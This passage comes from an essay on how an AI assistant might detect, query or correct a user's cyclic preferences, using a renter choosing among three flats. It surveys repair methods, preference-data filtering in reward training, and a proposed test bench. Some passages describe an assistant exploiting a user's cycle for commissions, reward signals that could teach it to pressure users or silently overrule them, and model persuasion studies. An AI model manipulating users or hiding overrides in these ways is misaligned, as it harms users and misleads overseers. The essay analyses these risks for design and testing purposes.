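The two experiments differed in several ways besides the lotteries. Herweg and colleagues called the rules "choice assistants" and left out the absurd ones, which may have made the sensible ones look better by comparison. They let people review together all the choices they had made under a rule, instead of one conflict at a time. They told people which option the assistant would have chosen, without calling people's own choices inconsistent. Nobody has varied these features one by one, so we don't know which mattered most.

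The results also depend on which participants are counted. In the main part of the experiment, 237 people saw how the lotteries' outcomes were paired. In their 2026 revision, Herweg and colleagues call a violation intentional if the person ends up rejecting the rule and still breaking it, and a mistake if the person ends up wanting the rule and following it. Of the transitivity violations that fit either description, 73% were intentional. The share was 43% when counting only people who had wanted the rule at the start, as Nielsen and Rehbeck did.

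An assistant's users won't have said beforehand whether they want their preferences to be transitive, so the higher figure is probably the better guide. Some users will thank the assistant for catching a mistake, and others will say they meant what they chose, so the assistant's question has to suit both.

### A question about three flats

The assistant could send the renter this message:

> You've made three choices between these flats:
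>
> 1. You picked Y over X. Y costs $150 a month less, and its commute is 8 minutes longer.
> 2. You picked Z over Y. Z costs $150 a month less, and its commute is 8 minutes longer.
> 3. You picked X over Z. X costs $300 a month more, and its commute is 16 minutes shorter.
>
> Whichever flat I book, you've picked another one over it. Would you like to change any of these choices?
>
> - Change the first, which puts X on top.
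> - Change the second, which puts Y on top.
> - Change the third, which puts Z on top.
> - Change more than one.
> - Leave them as they are.
> - I can't really compare some of these flats.
>
> If you leave them as they are, which flat should I book?

The message doesn't use the words "mistake" or "inconsistent" or state a rule the renter ought to follow. People can reconsider their choices without being given a rule. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2021), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, showed 596 Cornell students where their own hypothetical choices about retirement investments conflicted. After the students reconsidered, their choices were on average more consistent with almost all the principles tested.

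The assistant should not preselect an answer. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory experiment, people who did nothing kept their original choices, so leaving a conflict alone took the least effort. They later ran an online experiment in which all 500 participants had to say whether to keep the rule and whether to keep their choices. It tested only one rule, the independence axiom, but the answers followed much the same pattern as in the laboratory. The assistant can therefore require an answer, and it should shuffle the options so that no flat benefits from being listed first.

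The message tells the renter which flat each change would put on top. Without this, they might change the first choice because eight minutes now seem to matter, and be surprised to end up with the most expensive flat. The drawback is that some renters will pick whichever change leads to the flat they fancy, but that is still better than having the assistant withhold the consequences.

The assistant must accept "Leave them as they are" as an answer and not ask again. Nielsen and Rehbeck cite the economist Itzhak Gilboa and his colleagues, who argue that a person can sensibly keep both a general rule and a particular choice that conflicts with it. The renter still needs somewhere to live, so the message also asks for a booking instruction, which the assistant can follow even if the cycle remains.

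With three flats, if the renter reverses one or two of their choices, the result is always a ranking, but reversing all three produces the same cycle in the opposite direction. If that happens, the assistant can say so and ask only which flat to book. If the renter says they can't compare some of the flats, their preferences may have a gap instead of a cycle, and the assistant should find out which comparison they were unsure about.

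### When a question is worth asking

Every question takes up the user's time, so the assistant needs to estimate what an answer is worth. Let L be the loss if the assistant picks a different option from the one the user would have settled on. Let p be the chance that it would do so if it guessed, and s the chance that the question settles the matter. If c is the cost of asking, the question is worthwhile when

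s × p × L > c.

Suppose the wrong flat would cost the renter $1,200, or $100 for each month of the lease, and the wrong coffee would cost them five cents. An assistant that picks at random among three options will be wrong two times in three. Suppose also that asking the user resolves the cycle two times in three, roughly as often as Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects changed their intransitive choices to make them transitive. The table uses a value of $30 an hour for the user's time.

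| | Flat | Coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from the wrong option | $1,200 | $0.05 |
| Chance that a guess is wrong | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Chance that the question settles it | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Value of asking | $533 | $0.02 |
| Cost of asking | $2.50 (five minutes) | $0.50 (one minute) |

The assistant should ask the user about the flat but guess which coffee they want. The German results suggest that the two-in-three chance is too high, but asking would be worthwhile even if only one renter in 300 settled on a flat as a result. If the assistant already guessed right nine times in ten, the question about the flat would still be worth $80.

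A delay can cost the renter more than the five minutes. If missing out on the flat would also cost the renter $1,200, the assistant should wait for an answer only if the chance of losing the flat in the meantime is below about 44%. It is better to ask as soon as the third choice completes the cycle than on the morning the lease is due.

The coffee question can be worth asking too, if one answer covers many coffees. If the answer is worth about two cents a cup, a one-minute question pays for itself after 23 cups, provided the user's taste stays the same. The assistant could ask once which coffee to order from now on, and not bring it up again.

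People also differ in how much they want to be asked. Nielsen and Rehbeck let subjects rank an extra $1 against the chance to revise choices that broke a rule. When the rule was transitivity, about half ranked the revision higher. The stakes were low, so the other half may not have thought revising was worth a dollar.

### Running out of patience

The calculation treats each question separately, but a user who has already answered several may give the next one less thought. When Nielsen and Rehbeck charged $1 for choosing without a rule, people accepted more rules and so faced more conflicts. They left 33% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 65% at the last. In the main version of the experiment, the share rose only from 31% to 40%, which could be due to chance.

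If users tire in the same way, trivial questions make later ones less valuable. Suppose the assistant asks about coffee, lunch and headphones before it asks about the flat, and the chance that the renter resolves the last conflict falls from two in three to 35%. The question about the flat is then worth $280 instead of $533, a loss of about $250, which is far more than any of the earlier questions could have saved. The assistant should raise the most important conflict first and skip most of the small ones.

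Research on language models has mostly treated a question as a way to find out what an unclear request means. In *Clarify When Necessary* (2023), Michael Zhang and Eunsol Choi had a model generate possible user answers to a clarifying question, and ask the question when those answers varied widely. When the model could ask in only a tenth of cases, choosing them this way improved results about twice as much as choosing them at random. In 2024, with W. Bradley Knox, they trained models to judge a question by how the conversation would go afterwards, because a question looks less helpful than an answer when judged on the next message alone.

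The second idea also applies to the renter, because asking helps only after they reply. An assistant that relies on the first idea could miss the cycle. A renter who always follows the 10-minute rule would answer "X or Y?" the same way every time, and likewise for the other two pairs, so an assistant that checks for uncertainty one question at a time would find none. It also has to check whether the answers are consistent with each other.

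### Does the answer reveal a preference or create one?

Nielsen and Rehbeck treat revised choices as closer to what people really want, because people know more when they revise than when they first chose. This argument is convincing when the inconsistency was a slip. Someone who took $14.50 over the lottery but turned down $15 can see the mistake, and correcting it makes their choices match what they wanted all along.

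The renter isn't missing any information of this kind. They may know their 10-minute rule and still want their choices to be consistent, but that wish doesn't determine which of the three choices to change. So even if the renter has always wanted to be consistent, they may have formed their preference for X as the best of the three only when the assistant asked.

Other results suggest that people partly go along with whatever they are shown. In the online experiment with 500 people, participants changed their choices to fit the independence axiom in 31% of conflicts, and to fit its absurd opposite also in 31%. Those who changed their choices to fit the axiom made their first click after 28 seconds on average, compared with 41 seconds for those who dropped it. A quick change may mean someone feels strongly about the axiom, or that they didn't think about it for long. One participant wrote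 that the choices in conflict had been "the ones that troubled me most to choose", which suggests that some people were glad to follow the axiom instead of deciding for themselves.

An assistant can look at a user's later choices for signs that their answer reflects a lasting preference. Suppose the renter changes the first choice and explains that eight minutes each way do matter. If two new flats come up with commutes eight minutes apart and a $150 difference in rent, you would expect the renter to take the one with the shorter commute. If they take the cheaper flat again, their answer settled where to live this year but didn't change how they choose.

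An answer that the renter forms on the spot can still be a good basis for booking a flat. They have to sign a lease by Friday, and people often find out what they prefer only by having to decide. But the wording of the question then matters more, because a slanted question can easily sway someone who is still forming a view, even if it might not move someone whose view is firm. An assistant that presses the renter to be consistent has started to correct the cycle for them instead of just asking.

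The assistant should also record only what the renter decided, such as "Chose X for this lease after seeing all three choices." If it recorded "Cares more about commute than rent," it would be storing a general preference the renter didn't express, and it could apply that preference years later to a flat or a job that the renter would have judged differently.

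## Correcting the cycle for the user

The renter may leave all three choices unchanged or never answer the message. To act on a consistent ranking anyway, the assistant has to supply one. It could correct the cycle silently, by storing a repaired ranking and booking the top-ranked flat, or openly, by explaining the conflict, recommending a way to resolve it and letting the renter refuse.

*Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, by the pseudonymous forum writer niplav, describes two ways to handle a person's inconsistent preferences. Both start by finding the consistent preferences closest to the person's actual ones. One can then either tell the person about the conflict and the best way to resolve it, or act on the repaired preferences on their behalf. There are many ways to make the repair.

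### Finding the nearest ranking

niplav draws a person's preferences as arrows between options and counts how many arrows one must add or remove to get a ranking. When the person has compared every pair, this amounts to reversing as few preferences as possible. For the flats, this leaves a three-way tie between the single reversals that would each stop the money pump. Ties get worse on longer lists. One of niplav's examples has seven options with seven stated preferences among them, and 49 rankings are equally close to it.

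In a longer follow-up, niplav shows that finding even one nearest ranking is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every long list. niplav also proves that if every option in one group beats every option outside it, all the nearest rankings keep that group on top. Flat W, which beats the other three, would therefore stay first.

An assistant can break the cycle among the flats by reversing the weakest preference. The renter's weakest preference is for X over Z, which they choose only 60% of the time, and reversing it gives the ranking Z, Y, X. But the maximal lottery calculated from the same frequencies gives X the highest probability, one in two.

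A third method, HodgeRank, gives each option a number so that the differences between the numbers match the measured strengths of the preferences as closely as possible. It is much faster than searching for the nearest ranking. It ranks the flats Z, X, Y when the strengths are the log odds of the renter's choices. This ranking agrees with only one of the renter's three preferences, although other rankings agree with two.

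The results also depend on how one measures a preference's strength. The renter who values m minutes at 1.5m² dollars a month would pay almost $54 a month for each of the moves to Y and to Z, and almost $84 for the move back to X. If this renter also has the usual choice frequencies, their preference for X over Z is the least steady but worth the most money to them.

| Method | Strength measured by choice frequency | Strength measured in dollars |
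|---|---|---|
| Reverse the weakest preference | Z, Y, X | X, Z, Y or Y, X, Z |
| HodgeRank | Z, X, Y | X, Y, Z |
| Maximal lottery, likeliest flat | X (50%) | Y (44%) |

Each flat ranks first under at least one respectable method in the table, so a developer who earned a commission on any one of them could choose a method that favors it.

Repairing a cycle can also change preferences that were already consistent. niplav gives the example of someone whose preferences are consistent among fruits and among dairy products, but not across food in general. Ideally, a repair would leave their ranking of fruit unchanged. Neither the nearest-ranking method nor HodgeRank guarantees this, and niplav constructs cases in which none of the repaired rankings preserves the order of a consistent group of options. An assistant that used either method on a user's shopping list might therefore reorder the fruit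 even though the user had ranked it consistently.

These methods assume the person ought to have a ranking. In a summary of the work, niplav (2023) says its axioms were chosen "purely out of convenience" and that using them is not meant to endorse them as an ideal of rationality.

### Keeping only the preferences that hold up

When a person's preferences conflict, two methods from economics keep only the comparisons that the person's other choices support and leave the rest undecided.

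The economist Hiroki Nishimura calls what remains the transitive core. Write x ≽ y when the user likes x at least as much as y. Then x is above y in the core if, for every option z,

z ≽ x implies z ≽ y, and y ≽ z implies x ≽ z.

The core ranks x above y only if x does at least as well as y against every other option. The renter's preference for Y over X fails this test because they prefer X to Z but Z to Y. The other two preferences fail in the same way, so the core doesn't rank the three flats against each other. It does put W above all three, and it would put a flat with a longer commute and a higher rent below them. An assistant could therefore use the core to remove bad options from a shortlist without taking a position on the cycle.

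Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a different test in 2009, which also uses choices from longer lists. One option is unambiguously chosen over another if the person never picks the second when the first is available. A renter who always applies the 10-minute rule and picks Y from the full list of three never picks X when Y is available, and never picks Z when X is available. The comparison between Y and Z is ambiguous, because the renter picks Z when those are the only two flats but Y when X is also available. Y is therefore the only flat with no other flat unambiguously chosen over it.

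This relation can't form a cycle if the person picks something from every list. Nothing can be above their pick from the full list, because they picked it when everything else was available. For the renter, the method means showing them all three flats and accepting their answer.

The conclusion weakens as the assistant sees more choices. When flat V, with its 12-minute commute, is also on the list, the renter picks X even though Y is available. Y is then no longer unambiguously chosen over X, and no flat is unambiguously chosen over either of them. If the renter wavers, as the one with choice frequencies of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.60 does, they sometimes pick each flat, and the relation ranks none of them. Bernheim and Rangel let an analyst discard choices that rest on a misunderstanding, such as a misread rent. The relation can then rank more flats, but someone has to decide which choices to discard,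 and the 10-minute rule involves no misreading.

### Questions that can't reveal a cycle

An assistant can also keep the cycle out of its records. In a procedure that the statistician Christoph Jansen and colleagues described in 2022, the computer fills in whatever the user's answers imply. If the renter says they prefer Y to X and Z to Y, it records that they prefer Z to X without asking. For someone with a consistent ranking, an assistant could rank 100 flats with fewer than 600 well-chosen questions instead of asking about all 4,950 pairs.

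The renter's first two answers always imply a false third answer, so the ranking depends on which pair the assistant would have asked about last.

| Pair left until last | Answers the renter gives | Preference filled in | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Z | Y over X, Z over Y | Z over X | Z, Y, X |
| X and Y | Z over Y, X over Z | X over Y | X, Z, Y |
| Y and Z | Y over X, X over Z | Y over Z | Y, X, Z |

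These are the same three rankings that come from reversing one preference. The order of the questions determines which one results, so the procedure silently corrects the cycle even though the recorded answers look consistent. It also can't detect mistaken answers. If a user with transitive preferences gives one, the computer may infer other preferences from it and never ask the question that would expose the mistake.

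In *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (2025), Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues, including Jansen, defend building consistency in from the start. They distinguish empirical alignment, which fits an AI system to observed behaviour, from prescriptive alignment, which fits it to axioms stated in advance. They favour prescriptive alignment before deployment because they think people are better at stating sensible axioms than at following them. In their view, observed choices carry biases that more data won't remove, such as a tendency to choose the first or last option.

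This argument has some support, since most of Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects wanted their choices to be transitive, and many then made choices that weren't. But transitivity only requires that the renter have some ranking, and all six possible rankings of three flats satisfy it. The assistant still needs the renter's answers to choose among them, and the order of its questions is itself a source of bias. If it uses this procedure, it should at least ask about the last pair too, and treat a surprising answer as a reason to talk to the renter.

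### When people see their own cycles

Correcting a cycle openly depends on how people react when someone points out a conflict. Benjamin and colleagues studied this in an experiment on retirement investments. When a student's choices among several plans formed a cycle, the researchers told the student on screen that they "could not figure out how to rank" the plans and asked whether the student would like to. The student could enter a ranking or tick a box to decline.

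Of the 596 students, 237 came back for a second session two to four weeks later. Over the two sessions, they resolved 73% of the 591 cycles they were shown. Cycles fell from 38% of those possible at the start to 5% at the end. When students declined to rank the plans, the most common reason was that they didn't know which they preferred (46%). Only 15% said the plans were equally good.

This is the best evidence that people will give up a cycle when they see it, and Benjamin and colleagues suggest that a simplified version of their procedure, meant for financial advice, could impose transitivity. But the students were asked for a ranking, which can't contain a cycle, so anyone who answered counted as having resolved theirs. They could keep the cycle only by refusing the task. The researchers also checked whether students changed their answers merely because someone had asked. Students did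 so only 2% of the time when their answers were already consistent, but this check covered conflicts between two descriptions of the same choice, and the researchers ran no equivalent check for cycles.

The improvement also faded. Out of a possible three cycles, students averaged 1.1 at the start of the first session, 0.1 at the end of it, and 0.8 at the start of the second. Many still chose in a way that produced new cycles, and mostly they weren't reversing earlier answers, because most faced different sums of money the second time. A renter who accepts a ranking of X, Y and Z may likewise apply the 10-minute rule to the next three flats.

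Some evidence suggests that the revised choices were closer to what the students wanted. Their choices in the two sessions agreed 68% of the time before reconsideration and 72% after. If the students had made their choices more consistent only to please the researchers, there would be no reason for the two sets of revised choices to agree more. But the increase is small, and it covers all their choices, not just those in cycles.

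Before any of this, the students read about a game-show winner who prefers the first prize to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. About 54% of those who later returned said they could imagine feeling that way about some choices. They were still willing to rank their own investments, perhaps because they had no reason for those cycles. In the German experiment, where the lotteries were designed to give people a reason for cyclic preferences, nobody who had wanted transitivity changed their choices to make them transitive.

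### Arguments that work in both directions

An assistant that recommends a way out of the cycle gives the user a reason to change, as well as showing them the conflict. The closest precedent may be Kenneth MacCrimmon's 1968 work with business executives. As Benjamin and colleagues recount, he had the executives read arguments for and against several principles of decision theory, then discussed the principles with them for about half an hour. Most of their choices fitted the principles, either from the start or after the discussion. Later researchers worried that he had unintentionally steered them.

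Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky replaced the discussion with written arguments in 1974. They tested the sure-thing principle, a close relative of the independence axiom. Suppose two lotteries have tickets numbered 1 to 100 and both pay the same amount on tickets 26 to 100. Under the principle, the size of that shared payment should not affect which lottery a person prefers. Many people violate it when the shared payment makes one lottery pay the same prize on every ticket.

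In their first experiment, 29 people made hypothetical choices, read an argument for choosing the other way, and chose again. The most common pattern was still to break the principle. In a second experiment, people read arguments on both sides and found the case against the principle more convincing.

Bayle and colleagues note that a replication published in 2024 reached the same conclusion. Its 147 participants chose for real money. Those who had broken the principle read an argument for it, and those who had followed it read an argument for breaking it.

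| | Broke the principle at first | Followed it at first |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 60 | 87 |
| Switched after reading the argument | 32 | 33 |
| Share that switched | 53% | 38% |

Sixty people broke the principle before the arguments and 61 broke it afterwards. The argument for the principle persuaded some people, but the argument against it persuaded about as many. Some would probably have switched anyway, since people often answer differently the second time. The argument for the principle worked best on people who had broken it in the less common direction, for which nobody has offered a good reason.

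An argument for transitivity might still succeed. Transitivity is a simpler rule, and in Nielsen and Rehbeck's data it was one of only two rules for which Bayle and colleagues found a clear tendency to correct violations. They suggest that people may not recognise violations of the more complicated rules even when prompted. An assistant can show the renter a cycle in three lines but would need a paragraph to explain the sure-thing principle.

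The replication does suggest that an argument for consistency can sound convincing mainly because the user hears no other argument. The renter can also defend the cycle. Journey times vary, so saving eight minutes may not be worth $150 a month, while saving sixteen may well be worth $300. Nobody seems to have tested how many people would give up a cycle like this after reading both arguments. An assistant that recommends a ranking should also explain why the renter might leave the choices alone, preferably before the renter has to think of it.

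### How far a model's advice moves people

Users may also give an AI assistant's recommendation more weight than its reasons justify. In 2023, Sebastian Krügel and colleagues had people read advice from ChatGPT on whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. ChatGPT had argued for both answers on different occasions, and readers' judgements moved towards whichever answer they saw. This happened even when they knew the advice came from a chatbot, and they underestimated how much it had influenced them.

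Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran a much larger test in 2025, in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Models became up to 51% more persuasive when trained specifically to persuade, and up to 27% more persuasive when instructed to use particular strategies. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their statements less accurate.

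Neither experiment involved cyclic preferences. People may defend their political opinions more firmly than a weakly held ranking of flats, so the renter might be easier to persuade. If a model can persuade people of opposite answers to a moral question, the renter's agreement that Z is best doesn't show that the assistant found their true ranking, because they might have agreed just as readily that X is best.

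### Is there a consistent self underneath?

Every correction seems to assume that some ranking is right for this user. Sugden, Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux rejected that assumption in 2016, when they denied that people have an "inner rational agent" with consistent preferences.

"Preference purification and the inner rational agent" describes someone with perfect attention, memory, reasoning and self-control who walks into a cafeteria. He might still feel more like having cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and more like having fruit when the fruit is. He has made no mistake about either food, so removing every error from a person's thinking can still leave a preference that depends on the display.

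The renter is in much the same position. They know the rents and the commutes, and they can do the arithmetic. With better information and more time, they might still keep the 10-minute rule. The person who took $14.50 over a lottery but turned down $15 is different, because the conflict disappears once the lapse of attention is corrected. The criticism is therefore much weaker against correcting slips than against correcting a cycle that someone has reasons for.

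The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied in the same year that economists can speak of purified preferences without believing in an inner agent. In a passage quoted by Benjamin and colleagues, he describes them as "an account, which the agent can affirm or dispute", of what matters most to a real person. The assistant would then offer its ranking as a proposal, suggesting, for example, that the renter cares about being home by six and that flat X fits that. If the renter agrees with this description, the ranking has some authority, and nobody needs to claim that the renter already had it.

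This reply works only if the person hears the account. If an assistant corrects the cycle silently, the renter has nothing to affirm or dispute, and the assistant can only claim that its method found what the renter really wanted. The table of repair methods makes that claim hard to believe.

### Keeping correction gentle

Correction is easiest to defend when the assistant discloses it, the user can reverse it, and neither the assistant nor its developer gains from the result.

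The assistant has to disclose which of the renter's choices it proposes to overrule. It could say that it recommends Z because the renter's preference for X over Z was the least steady of the three, and that X would come first if the renter cares more about the commute than their choices suggest. The renter can then object to the reason as well as the flat, and also learns that a different rule would have given a different answer.

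The assistant should store the original choices alongside the repaired ranking so that it can restore them on request. It should also explain the correction before the renter signs a lease, because the renter can cancel a reservation but may be bound by a lease for a year. If the assistant can't reach the renter before a deadline and has authority to act, it should favour whichever flat is easiest to give up later.

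A commission on one of the flats gives the developer a stake in the result. Removing commissions doesn't fully solve the problem, because an assistant that tries several repair methods and then reports one can still reach whatever result it favours. It should choose a method before it knows which flat that method would put first, and use the same method for every user unless they ask for another.

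For small purchases, a user may be happy for the assistant to correct cycles without mentioning each one. They can give permission in advance, up to a spending limit, and review a log whenever they want. The correction is still disclosed, since the user knows it happens and can stop it.

The assistant should also treat a corrected ranking as temporary. The Cornell students' cycles had largely returned within a month, so the renter's agreement to put X first applies to this lease and is little evidence of what they will prefer for the next one. When the renter starts looking again, the assistant should go back to relying on the choices they actually make.

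## Training and testing each policy

An assistant can go back to the renter's actual choices only if its developer has kept them. Developers who train models on preference data often treat a cycle as an error and remove or reverse some of the choices in it before training.

### Cycles removed before training

In one of the largest examples, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, filtered 40 million comparisons from more than 40 public sources down to 26 million. People checked a small part of the data, and the team trained a "gold" reward model on that part. One of the later filters kept a comparison only if it agreed with the gold model and with either a second reward model or a panel of language models. No reward model can agree with all three comparisons in a cycle, so this filter removes at least one comparison from every cycle that reaches it.

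The team knows that some of these cycles may be real, writing that human preferences are "often intransitive and context-dependent" and that not all the discarded comparisons are wrong or useless. They tried reversing discarded comparisons and adding them back, which raised their best model's average score on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6. Many of the reversals probably corrected mistakes. But the team noticed that the benchmarks mostly contain pairs with a clear winner, so the scores are weak evidence about comparisons where each answer had some advantage.

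In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) filter the data used to train language models to judge other models' answers. They had Qwen2.5-Max compare answers from 14 other models. Where its preferences formed a loop, they ranked the answers by number of wins and dropped the comparisons that contradicted the ranking, which removed about 20% of the data. When a small model trained on the remaining data judged answers, 50.50% of them were caught in loops, compared with 64.28% for one trained on all the data. Dropping 20% at random made little difference. The filtering made the judge more consistent, but its agreement with human annotators rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%. Yu and colleagues attribute the loops to low-quality data. They say that open-ended tasks lack "a universally accepted preference order", but their stated limitations don't mention that a loop might be genuine.

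*Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removes cycles during training. The model being trained writes several answers to a question, and a language model compares them in pairs. An algorithm then ranks the answers, discards every verdict that contradicts the ranking, and rewards each answer by its remaining wins minus its remaining losses. A model trained this way scored 52.9% on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult requests, compared with 51.6% for a model trained with each answer's plain win rate as the reward. Each figure varied by about a point between runs.

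Liu, Zhang and colleagues found that 85% of the verdicts their method discarded in simulations were errors, but the simulations assumed a true ranking existed. They acknowledge that preferences can be genuinely intransitive when answers are good in different ways, and that the method may then discard valid verdicts.

The method would have to break a tie among the three flats, because each has one win and one loss. If the algorithm happens to put Z first, it discards the renter's preference for X over Z and gives Z a reward of 1, Y a reward of 0 and X a reward of −1. A different tie-break would put X or Y first. The filter therefore gives one flat a clear lead that nothing in the renter's choices supports, whereas all three would have had the same reward without it.

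This is silent correction, and it happens before the assistant first talks to the renter. A model trained on the filtered choices can't warn the renter about a cycle or ask about it, because the cycle is no longer in the data.

The data in these three projects came from many people or from language models, so most of the cycles were probably disagreements or slips. Developers who use the same tools on one user's history could erase a cycle that reflects the user's real preferences. They can guard against this by keeping the original choices and checking whether the trained model still reproduces a known cycle. *TrustJudge* (2025) supplies a suitable measure, the Non-Transitivity Ratio, which is the share of all sets of a given size in which a judge's verdicts violate transitivity. A lower ratio is usually better for a judge. But a model of a renter who always applies the 10-minute rule should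 have a ratio of 1 on flats X, Y and Z, and a ratio of 0 would mean that something had erased the cycle.

### A proposed test bench

Nobody seems to have tested the four responses side by side. The rest of this section proposes a way to do so. Its figures for the simulated users come from arithmetic, not experiments.

The bench has three kinds of simulated users:

- a user with a planted cycle, such as the renter, who either always follows the 10-minute rule or has choice frequencies of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.60
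- a transitive user whose circumstances change, such as the adviser who always picks the meeting place nearest to that day's teaching
- a transitive user who makes mistakes, such as a renter who ranks the flats Z, Y, X but picks the wrong one in a tenth of comparisons

Each user is a short program, so the developer knows exactly what that user prefers. A language model can turn the program's answers into natural sentences, but it shouldn't choose the answers.

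The assistant doesn't know which kind of user it has. Suppose it asks about all three pairs, then asks about all three again. The table shows how often the answers form a cycle, assuming the users don't remember their earlier answers and the adviser gets each question on a randomly chosen teaching day.

| Simulated user | Cycle in the first round | Same cycle in both rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Renter who always follows the 10-minute rule | 100% | 100% |
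| Renter with frequencies of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.60 | 36% | 11% |
| Adviser | 33% | 9% |
| Transitive renter who errs a tenth of the time | 9% | 0.7% |

Repeating the questions rules out most mistakes, but it does little to distinguish the wavering renter from the adviser. For that, the assistant has to notice the weekday. The bench should therefore include the date with every answer, along with irrelevant details, and leave the assistant to find the connection between the weekday and the answers.

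Some of the lists should also include flat W, which the user prefers to each of the other three. An assistant that books any other flat has failed, whichever response it follows.

### What each training signal rewards

An assistant that follows the user's choices would earn a reward during training each time the user accepts a suggestion. This rewards the assistant for leading the renter round the cycle, as the earlier example of 30 suggestions showed. The developer can remove that incentive by giving one reward per completed booking. But the order of the comparisons would still determine which flat the renter books, and the reward wouldn't discourage the assistant from choosing that order.

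To profit from the cycle, an assistant needs a reward for revenue and a pair-based model of one user that predicts which switches they will accept. No developer should release such an assistant, but the bench needs one to check that its measures can detect exploitation. If the measures can't detect an assistant built to exploit the renter, they won't detect one that learned to do so in training, as the models in the experiments by Williams and colleagues learned to manipulate.

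An honest assistant could use the same pair-based model to warn the renter about a money pump, but the model can wrongly represent the adviser as having cyclic preferences. In the hybrid model of Huang and colleagues, both the rewards and the strength of the cyclic part depend on the prompt. Such a model could learn a separate ranking for each day if the prompt includes the weekday, but otherwise it can at best learn the cycle.

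An assistant that asks the user to reconcile conflicting choices would be rewarded in training when its booking matches the choices the user then confirms. This could teach it to word the question so that people agree quickly, or to keep asking until they give in. The developer can reduce this risk by giving the same reward whether the user changes their choices or keeps them, and by subtracting a penalty for each question. Holding back part of the reward until the user has lived with the result for a while would also help.

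An assistant that corrects the renter's preferences would be rewarded for agreeing with a repaired ranking. This signal is the easiest to collect, because the developer needs nothing more from the renter after the repair. But the assistant would get full reward even if it overruled the renter without saying so, and the reward would depend on the repair method. If the assistant also gathers the choices used for the repair, it can make its task easier by asking about only two of the three pairs, so that no cycle appears. The developer should require it to ask about the third pair and to disclose any choice it overrules.

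### Five measures

The bench would record five things about each assistant:

- the money or value the user loses over a sequence of offers
- how much the outcome changes when the options arrive in a different order
- how often the assistant treats a transitive user as cyclic
- how many questions it asks per decision
- whether the user still endorses the result later

The first measure can be based on fees for a user with a cycle, because fees are easier to count than how much worse one flat is than another, which nobody can say for such a user. The loss can be whatever the user paid beyond the cost of switching directly to the flat they ended up with. For transitive users, the developer can add the difference in value between their best option and the one they got.

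Suppose the renter holds X, and an agency offers the next flat in the cycle 30 times, at $10 a switch. The assistant accepts whenever the renter says yes, and the fee doesn't affect the renter's answers. A renter who always follows the 10-minute rule loses $300. On average, the wavering renter loses about $200, and the transitive renter who errs a tenth of the time loses about $77. The developer therefore has to compare any loss with the loss for a user who only makes mistakes, because a loss alone isn't proof that the assistant mishandled a cycle. An assistant that never paid to return to a flat the renter had given up would limit the loss to $10 in all three cases.

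An assistant can score well on some measures by doing badly on others. One that never looks for cycles raises no false alarms and asks no questions, but it will take the renter through all 30 switches. The bench should therefore report how many planted cycles the assistant missed alongside its false alarms. It should also keep the five results separate, because adding them up would require deciding how many questions are worth a dollar, which differs between users.

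### Shuffling the three flats

For the second measure, the bench gives the assistant the same three flats in different orders. The table shows how often the wavering renter ends up in Z. The assistant that follows the renter's preferences compares the first two flats on the list, then compares the winner with the last one. The profiting assistant earns a commission on Z. The asking assistant's renter is programmed to change the first choice, which puts X on top. The correcting assistant uses the choice frequencies to find the least steady preference and reverses it.

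| Assistant | X last on the list | Y last on the list | Z last on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows each choice | 32% | 32% | 68% |
| Profits from the cycle | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| Asks the renter | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Corrects the cycle | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The assistant that follows its user fails the test because the order of the list changes the result by 36 percentage points. Some change is normal even without a cycle. For the transitive renter who errs a tenth of the time, the same assistant would produce Z in 81% or 90% of cases depending on the order, a difference of 9 points.

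The profiting assistant passes with a perfect score because it ignores the order it receives and always saves Z for last. To catch it, the developer has to shuffle the commissions as well as the flats. If X's agency pays the commission instead, this assistant saves X for last, and the renter's chance of ending up in Z falls from 68% to 32%, although neither the flats nor the renter's preferences have changed. The commission doesn't affect the other three assistants. The same test would work for sponsored listings or for flats that the developer owns.

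The correcting assistant's perfect score shows that its result is stable, but it doesn't show that Z is the right flat. An assistant that always booked the most expensive flat would also get a perfect score. The asking assistant's result depends entirely on how the developer programmed the renter to reply. A renter programmed to pick the first answer in the message could end up in any of the flats.

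### Language models have intransitive preferences too

A finding from September 2026 gives developers a reason not to have language models play the users, even though models can hold a conversation and programs can't. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested seven open-weight models on pairs drawn from sets of 50 items. The models had to decide which joke was funnier, which person a runaway car should sacrifice, which city had more people, or which isotope had the longer half-life. They saw every pair in both orders and with four wordings of the instructions.

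Chawla and colleagues tested for strong stochastic transitivity. Under this condition, if a model picks A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time, it must pick A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. A person can break the condition and still have a ranking, as in Xing's example of differences that are hard to notice. So the researchers compared the number of violations with the number that a single ranking with random noise would produce.

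The models exceeded that number in nearly every combination of model and task, so sampling noise can't explain the result. The models still exceeded it when the researchers looked at one wording and one order at a time. Some of the violations were cycles. For example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

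Chawla and colleagues suggest that each model switches between several consistent rankings, much as the adviser does, rather than concluding that its underlying preferences are cyclic. In most cases, a statistical model with several rankings predicted new choices at least as well as one with a single ranking. But switching can't explain all the excess violations, because they appeared in all four tasks for Google's Gemma 4 31B, and the method found only one ranking in three of those tasks. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that correlated errors across comparisons could look like several rankings. Models might also weigh differences between attributes as Tversky's students did, which the paper mentions but doesn't test.

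A language model told to play a user with one fixed ranking may not stick to it. Whatever the cause, the developer then can't tell the inconsistencies planted for the test from the model's own.

### Why a language model is an unsafe judge

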